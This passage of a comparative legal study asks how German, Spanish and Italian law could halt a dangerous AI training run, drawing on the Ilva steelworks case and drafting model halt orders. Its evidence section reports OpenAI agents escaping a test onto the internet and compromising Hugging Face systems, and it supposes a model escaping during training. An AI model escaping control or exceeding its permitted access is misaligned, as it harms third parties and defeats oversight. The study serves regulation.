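In July the Court of Appeal ordered a halt regardless of any such amendment and gave the companies 90 days to carry it out safely. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Former Ilva site, Milan Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that the judges considered asbestos and fine dust each a sufficient reason. L'Indipendente's *L’Ilva è un pericolo per la salute, la Corte d’Appello* (2026) reports that about two tonnes of asbestos were still in the plant and that the company said it could remove them only at the end of the equipment's life. Mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, was four times as common as expected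 in Taranto and neighbouring Statte.

On fine dust, the judges relied on official health assessments, which had found significantly more deaths and hospital admissions near the plant than further away. This was despite the dust staying within legal limits and the plant producing far less than its permit allowed. The companies may restart once they have removed all the asbestos and reduced the dust to a level that would be safe at full production.

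Il Sole 24 Ore's *Steel knots* (2026) reports Ilva's objection that the judges had taken the place of the authorities responsible for permits. A ministry with technical staff is better equipped than a civil court to set emission limits. But the judges could identify a danger without inventing a standard, because the state's own assessments had already described that danger. On 29 October 2026 the United Sections, the Court of Cassation's most authoritative panel, rejected the companies' appeals. According to Pace's *Ex Ilva, la Cassazione conferma lo stop all'area a caldo* (2026), the court found that the lower-court judges had followed the precautionary principle without violating proportionality.

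The government had adopted another decree-law on 13 October, but it was much more cautious than the 2012 one. It did not let production continue, but it allowed the commissioners to keep the equipment preheated at least until the Court of Cassation ruled, and until 15 December at the latest. This kept a restart possible, since a blast furnace may not survive cooling down, and it arguably respected the court's order because preheating produces no steel. The EU ruling probably explains much of this caution. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Dl lavoratori ex Ilva* reports that the Senate approved the conversion bill in a confidence vote on 26 November. The Chamber passed an amended text on 2 December, so the bill had to go back to the Senate.

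### The claims of workers and the operator

Stopping the hot area affects people far from Taranto. On 8 October the operator also announced a temporary stop at its plants in Genoa and Novi Ligure, and the two mayors called the stop completely unacceptable (LaPresse, *Ex Ilva, stop temporaneo ai siti di Genova e Novi Ligure*, 2026). The October decree-law provides wage support until June 2027 (Quero, *Ex Ilva, governo*, 2026), but workers continued their protest (Teleborsa, *ex Ilva, Governo vara il decreto con tutele per lavoro e impianti*, 2026).

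The Court of Cassation did not treat these jobs as a reason to keep the hot area running. As quoted in Sky TG24's *Ex Ilva, Cassazione rigetta ricorso* (2026), it held that the right to work and the right to health should not conflict, because the Constitution protects only healthy and safe work, and that the state should protect employment through economic and social policy. This convincingly answers a company that uses its workforce to justify polluting, but it is less help to a 55-year-old steelworker whose wage support ends in June. In 2013, the Constitutional Court had weighed such workers' interest in employment directly against health.

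The operator's interests mainly affect how a court orders a shutdown. In Ilva's case, the court allowed 90 days to shut down safely, limited the order to the hot area, and set conditions for restarting. The economic loss from stopping was also smaller than it would have been in 2012. The Il Foglio editorial *Ilva set to shut down following the Milan Court of Appeal’s ruling* (2026) put the company's losses at €50 million a month and its debts at €8 billion.

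### Seizing a training run

A judge could also use preventive seizure against the AI developer without waiting for the government to act. In case B, prosecutors could easily name a crime. Since the training run contributes to the attacks, the judge could seize the developer's chips even if someone else controls the copies. Italian courts also accept that data can be seized, so the judge could seize saved copies of the model in Italy, but not those already abroad.

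Case A is much harder, because training a model that may later prove dangerous is not in itself a crime. Residents could try a collective injunction, which does not depend on a crime, but the Taranto case took five years and a training run takes months. They also could not rely on the EU directive, because it covers pollution, not software.

The government could also intervene on the developer's side. If it declared the data centre of strategic national interest, and a court accepted that a data centre is an industrial plant, the 2023 rules could allow the training run to continue even after a judge had seized the chips. The 36-month limit added by the Constitutional Court would not stop the run, because the developer would have finished the model long before the limit expired.

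## Which power would support stopping a private AI project

No court in Germany, Spain or Italy appears to have ruled on an order to stop a training run, so any answer has to draw on rules that judges developed for reactors, restaurants and steelworks. Legal scholars have written more about switching off AI systems already in use than about stopping their training. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compared forty laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe and Asia and found only seven with binding rules on stopping. None of them fully sets out when a stopped system may start again.

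In case A, government experts fear what the finished model could do, and the company disputes their findings. In case B, copies of the unfinished model are already disrupting hospitals and electricity suppliers. In case C, a foreign army depends on the model.

| Country and case | Best basis | Next best | Unavailable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, A | Urgent federal statute, with a police-law order until it passes | Police law alone, for some days | States of tension and defence; economic security statutes | Only local authorities can act at once, and on a forecast |
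| Germany, B | Police law | Criminal seizure; limits on electricity use | State of defence, except in an extreme foreign attack | A local order against a national problem |
| Germany, C | Urgent federal statute | Police law | Economic security statutes as a safety ban | The state of defence contains no halt power |
| Spain, A | Decree-law with a minister's order | Control of the data lines under telecommunications law | Alarm, exception and siege | A decree-law may not "affect" constitutional rights |
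| Spain, B | Suspension under the civil protection law | State of exception with Article 26 | Siege, unless the attack targets the state itself | The suspension power may cover only bystanders |
| Spain, C | State of siege with Article 26 | Decree-law | National Security Act as a safety ban | Needs 176 votes in Congress |
| Italy, A | New decree-law with a prime-ministerial decree | Data protection order, if the training data is unlawful | War powers; preventive seizure | Lapses after 60 days without conversion |
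| Italy, B | Preventive seizure by a judge | New decree-law | War powers | Does not reach copies abroad |
| Italy, C | New decree-law | War powers under Article 78 | Switching off devices under Decree-law 105/2019 | Article 78 has never been used |

The entries under "unavailable" are fairly reliable because most follow from the wording of the constitutions and statutes. The entries under "best basis" are inferences, and the least certain is that Spain's civil protection law could be used against the company that causes the danger.

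### When harm or war has begun

In case B, a German city can act on the day it learns of the attacks. The general police clause requires a danger likely to cause harm soon, and here the harm has started. The city's public order authority would order the developer to stop, declare the order immediately enforceable and defend it in urgent proceedings before the administrative court. The halt could last as long as the danger, but the authority would have to reconsider it as the facts changed.

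The city would also have to explain how each new version of the model reaches the attackers, because German police law assigns responsibility to whoever directly causes a danger. The developer is responsible if its own servers pass the versions on. If thieves take them without the developer's knowledge, the developer can argue that it is a victim. In that case, the city could still stop the run, but only under the stricter rules for bystanders, and the state would have to compensate the developer.

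In Spain, a regional official could suspend the developer's activities under the civil protection law without a vote, for as long as strictly necessary. The developer could challenge the order in the ordinary courts. If the courts ruled that the power covers only bystanders, the government would have to ask Congress for a state of exception. Article 26 would then fit the developer well, but the halt could last at most 60 days.

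An Italian prosecutor could probably stop the project faster than the government, because attacks on hospitals are crimes and a seizure needs no new law. The seizure has no fixed end date, and a panel of judges can review it. The government might still want a decree-law, since seizing the chips in one building does not forbid the developer from renting chips elsewhere.

In case C, both German chambers would have to pass a statute, whether or not a state of defence had been declared. The Spanish cabinet could adopt a decree-law the same evening and replace it once Congress had voted for a state of siege. The Italian government could also start with a decree-law and later ask parliament for wider powers under Article 78. The company could go to court in all three countries, but a judge is very unlikely to rule that keeping a model from an invading army is disproportionate.

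### Proving a danger before any harm

Case A depends on what a government can prove about an unfinished model. By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI models can attack computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two models, from the American company OpenAI, broke into it without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience now. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because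 a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time.

A company's lawyer could build a stronger argument on the test conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target as an enterprise network, which leaves open how the models would fare against the controls of a power station. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets.

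A developer's own assessment may be the government's best evidence. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level, which covers, for example, models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. A company that had published such a statement could hardly dismiss the government's forecast as speculation.

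A model's abilities alone do not make it a danger in the legal sense, because harm also requires that someone misuse the model or that it escape control. Suppose experts are 90% sure that the finished model could take over a grid's control system. They also see a 10% chance that criminals obtain a copy within a year, and a 50% chance that those criminals would use it to cause a blackout. The combined probability is 4.5%. German police law allows action on a low probability when the possible harm is great, so 4.5% might be enough in principle. But a judge would ask what the 10% is based on and why the harm is expected soon. The government therefore needs evidence about the developer's security and release plans as well as the model's abilities.

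The developer would propose a milder measure that lets it finish the model and forbids only its release. An American case that Perez recounts supports this. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a method of bypassing their safeguards. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter against that method. The government could reply that a ban on release does not contain a model that its developer is still testing. Perez also describes an incident in July in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way onto the open internet during an internal test with reduced safeguards, and 700 of them compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

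A court would probably insist on evidence about the particular project, as the judges in Kassel did after the nuclear moratorium. Perez describes a similar American ruling. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the moratorium because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second order to the same effect, and an appeals court later held that this was not contempt of court.

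The main reason to prefer a statute or decree-law in case A is that legislators usually have more room to rely on forecasts than officials do. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* assigns risk reduction to ordinary procedures, such as requirements and inspections, and reserves emergency powers for urgent situations that existing crisis management cannot handle. Under this distinction, case A is a matter for risk regulation. It looks like an emergency largely because none of the three countries requires a licence for large training runs.

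### Germany: a police order and an urgent statute

In case A, police law would probably support a halt of a few days while the authority checks the experts' findings, but not a halt of several months, which needs a decision by parliament. If the courts treat commercial training as research, Article 5 of the Basic Law would allow a halt only to protect other constitutional interests, such as life and health.

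Suppose the data centre stands in a city in North Rhine-Westphalia. With invented facts, the order might read as follows:

> Under section 14(1) of the Public Order Authorities Act, the city orders the following of the developer and the data centre operator:
>
> 1. The developer stops training model M within two hours. It first saves one copy, which the city seals.
> 2. Until this order ends, the developer does not resume training or send any full or partial copy of the model out of the building.
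> 3. The operator disconnects only the chips listed in the annex and keeps all other customers supplied.
> 4. This order ends after 14 days, or earlier if the federal experts withdraw their finding.
> 5. Clauses 1 to 3 apply at once, even if the developer or operator sues, because nobody can recall a copy sent abroad.
>
> The city makes this order because federal experts tested the unfinished model on 2 December and, in nine of ten attempts, it took control of a replica of the regional grid's control system. The developer told the city on 4 December that it considers the replica unrealistic. The experts need 14 days to repeat the test on an exact copy of the real system. A ban on release would not be enough, because two unexplained downloads in November suggest that outsiders can reach the model.

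This order avoids the main mistakes of 2011 because the city heard the developer, made its own decision, stated facts about this model and this building, and considered a milder measure. Clause 2 is the most doubtful part. The city can forbid the developer to send a copy out of a building in its territory, but it probably cannot forbid the developer to resume the training in Bavaria, where other authorities are responsible.

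The 14 days would also give parliament time to legislate. The emergency brake of April 2021 took 14 days from first draft to entry into force, and the bank rescue act of October 2008 took five days from the cabinet to entry into force. A federal statute on dangerous training runs could probably rest on the Federation's power over economic law, if parliament could show that the country needs a uniform rule. The statute would have to name the responsible authority, define the findings that justify a halt, limit how long a halt can last and expressly cover transfers of the model.

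Parliament's description of the project must also comply with Article 19(1) of the Basic Law, which bars restrictive laws for a single case. *Einzelfallgesetze* (2009), a note by the Bundestag's research service, explains that, regardless of the number of cases, the wording must be abstract enough that nobody can foresee exactly how many cases, and which ones, the law will cover.

The Federal Constitutional Court applied this test in 1961 to a rule on pharmacies in railway stations. Members of the parliamentary committee had named the complainant's pharmacy in Frankfurt, then the only one of its kind. The court still found the rule general, because a second pharmacy was planned in Nuremberg and others might follow. In 1999 the court added that abstract wording may not disguise a law aimed at one case. It also accepts a statute for a single case if only one such case exists and there are objective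 reasons to regulate it.

A ban on training "any model that has taken control of a power grid's control system in an official test" would therefore be general, even if only one model had done so, because competitors could soon build another. A ban on training "with 9,000 to 11,000 chips in a data centre shared with at least two banks" would be a disguised law against one company. A limit on computing power would be general and easy to check, but it might miss a project that reaches the same ability with fewer chips.

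The risk of losing under the single-case rule seems modest. As of 2009, the Constitutional Court had never struck down a law under the rule, which covers only acts of parliament, so an ordinance or order based on a general statute may name the developer. Parliament could also expropriate the model, since the court does not apply the rule to expropriation statutes. But the court allows expropriation by statute only in narrowly defined cases, and the state would have to pay for the model.

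### Spain: a decree-law after judgment 136/2024

None of Spain's three emergency states fits case A, because the state of alarm and Article 26 both require that something has already gone wrong. A decree-law requires only an urgent need for new rules, so the cabinet could adopt one as soon as it had the test results.

Judgment 136/2024 makes this route legally safer. Under the 2021 test, the developer could have argued that a complete halt was severe enough to suspend its freedom of enterprise, which the Constitution never allows. *De la limitación suspensiva a la limitación proporcional* (Porras Gómez, 2026) interprets the new doctrine as permitting very severe limits even without a declared emergency, if they are proportionate and respect the essential content of the right.

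Porras Gómez also gives the government reasons for caution. The passage that changed the doctrine was not necessary to decide the case. He argues that measures to protect health have a stronger presumption of constitutionality because Article 43 of the Constitution obliges the state to protect health. He warns that governments may extend the same reasoning to vaguer public interests. Halting a training run to protect the electricity grid could be such an extension. The preamble should therefore describe what a long blackout would do to patients on ventilators, rather than rely on economic damage alone.

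In 2025, the Constitutional Court upheld the power to close establishments under the Basque health law. Vox had argued that this was a very intense limit on business adopted outside the three emergency states (BOE, 2025). The power concerned infection, so the ruling supports a halt for other dangers only by analogy.

The decree-law would describe the dangerous activity and leave the individual halt to a minister, whose order could read:

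> Under Article 2 of the Royal Decree-law on dangerous AI training, the minister for digital transformation orders the developer (1) to save the current state of model M and stop the training by 20:00 today; (2) not to continue it in Spain or abroad, either itself or through a company it controls; and (3) to keep its security staff at work and report any access to the saved copies within an hour. The halt lasts 30 days, or less if a new official test shows that the model lacks the ability described below or if Congress rejects the decree-law. In an official test on 2 December, the model took control of a replica of the national grid's control system. The developer expects to finish the training on 23 December. Its written objections of 4 December concern the realism of the replica, which the ministry is having checked.

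The 30 days match the deadline for the vote in Congress. The developer could challenge the order in the Audiencia Nacional, the national court that reviews ministers' acts. In especially urgent cases, Spanish administrative judges can decide on interim relief within two days, before hearing the other side.

Spain's ban on decree-laws that "affect" constitutional rights would probably not defeat a 30-day halt, given the Rumasa ruling of 1983. The more serious objection is that the halt would need an organic law if training a commercial model counts as scientific creation under Article 20. No court seems to have ruled on this question. A cautious government would start preparing an organic law on the day it adopted the decree-law.

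### Italy: testing a new decree-law

An Italian decree-law faces fewer obstacles in case A, since Article 77 contains no list of protected rights. The Constitutional Court's case law suggests that the decree should have four features. Its preamble should describe the test and the expected end of the training run, so that the urgency does not rest on general remarks about AI. The decree should cover no other subject. It should describe a type of model, because a decree against one named company would face strict review. And it should contain a closed list of measures for the prime minister to choose from, as the pandemic decree-law that the Court upheld in 2021 did.

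The prime minister could then issue the following decree:

> The President of the Council of Ministers, having heard the developer and the National Cybersecurity Agency, decrees under Article 1 of the Decree-law on dangerous AI training that the developer must suspend the training of model M for 30 days. The developer has six hours to save its work and shut down the run safely. During the suspension it may not resume the training elsewhere or give anyone else the means to do so. The training may restart early if the Agency confirms in writing that the developer has secured all copies and that the model no longer passes the test of 2 December. The grounds are that the unfinished model took control of a replica of the grid's control system in that test, and that the Agency found eleven former employees could still open the saved copies. The developer has not yet closed this access.

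Clause 3 follows a practice from aviation. Perez notes that when the US authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they set no return date and allowed aircraft to fly again only after their operators had made the required corrections. A halt under an Italian decree-law also needs an end date, because an open-ended halt would be hard to defend as temporary.

The developer could ask the administrative court in Rome to suspend the prime minister's decree. It would probably challenge the evidence first, then argue that closing the employees' access was a milder measure than stopping the run. The second argument is strong in this hypothetical case, and the government would have to explain why it could not wait a day for the developer to change its passwords. A developer with better security would be harder to stop, which is appropriate if the danger comes from theft. If the experts fear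 that the model itself may escape during training, the government has to state this in the decree and support it with test results.

If parliament failed to convert the decree-law in time, the halt would retroactively lose its legal basis, but by then the developer would already have lost the full 30 days.

### The Italian order against ChatGPT

Italy has already halted an AI service under ordinary law, which required neither a declared emergency nor a vote in parliament. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, the Italian data protection authority (the Garante) issued an urgent order temporarily banning OpenAI, the chatbot's developer, from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked the service there. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority had opened its inquiry on its own initiative after press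 reports.

On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to take several measures, including an information campaign (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave EU citizens a form for refusing the use of their data in training. The Garante then let ChatGPT return (IAPP, *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*). At the start of 2025 it also restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy, 2026).

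In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data before it began. The court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because OpenAI had had a recognised establishment in Ireland since February 2024, so the Irish authority should have taken over the case. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the rules, and its judgment did not cover the 2023 ban. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine in Europe and none still in force.

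The 2023 order stopped a service for users in Italy but did not stop OpenAI from training models in the United States. A similar order could reach the developer in case A more directly, because its training takes place domestically and probably uses personal data. The Roman court's objection would not apply to a company whose only EU seat is in Italy, because that company answers to the Italian authority. German and Spanish data protection authorities have the same power under the same EU regulation.

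But the authority would have to find a data protection violation, and it could not use one as a pretext for protecting the power grid. The developer could also restart once it had corrected the violation, even if the model was still as dangerous. The ChatGPT order, which imposed a quick halt and set clear conditions for return, is therefore a better example of procedure than of legal basis.

### Limits common to all three countries

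The European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' property through Article 1 of its first Protocol, which all three countries have ratified. The European Court of Human Rights normally treats a temporary ban on an activity as a control on the use of property. The ban must have a sufficiently clear legal basis and a public purpose, and must strike a fair balance between that purpose and the company's interests. Compensation is relevant to the balance, but states do not always have to pay it. In 2018 the Court rejected a complaint by an Irish mussel company that had lost a season's seed fishing, and later much of its income, because of a temporary ban. The Court took into account that the company had not had to stop all its operations. A developer with only one project could argue that its burden is heavier.

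Article 15 of the Convention allows states to derogate from (depart from) many of its guarantees in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Case C would qualify, and a very severe version of case B might. The Court has accepted that a state need not wait for an attack before derogating, but a disputed forecast about an unfinished model would be a weak ground. The government would also gain little by derogating, because the right to property already allows proportionate limits. Germany, Spain and Italy all closed businesses in 2020 without derogating.

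EU law does not provide the missing power to stop a training run. As Perez explains, the AI Act lets the European Commission make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, but this power covers only the model's availability on the market. A developer could also argue that a national ban on training conflicts with the AI Act or with the free movement of services. The government would answer that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

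None of the three model orders can bring back a copy that has already left the country, but export controls may help before that happens. The EU regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, lets a member state forbid the export of unlisted items for reasons of public security. It also covers software sent electronically. A model that can attack power grids would probably count as a dual-use item. Germany's economics ministry can also forbid an individual foreign transaction for up to six months if it endangers essential security interests. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 was an export control measure. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it had to withdraw the two models from everyone.

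However, the dual-use rules mainly concern exports from the EU. If the developer sent its saved copy from Madrid to Munich before the Spanish order arrived, Spain could punish the company for a later breach but could not switch off chips in Bavaria. Spain would have to persuade the German authorities to act, and in case A they would probably have to start with a police order lasting a few days.
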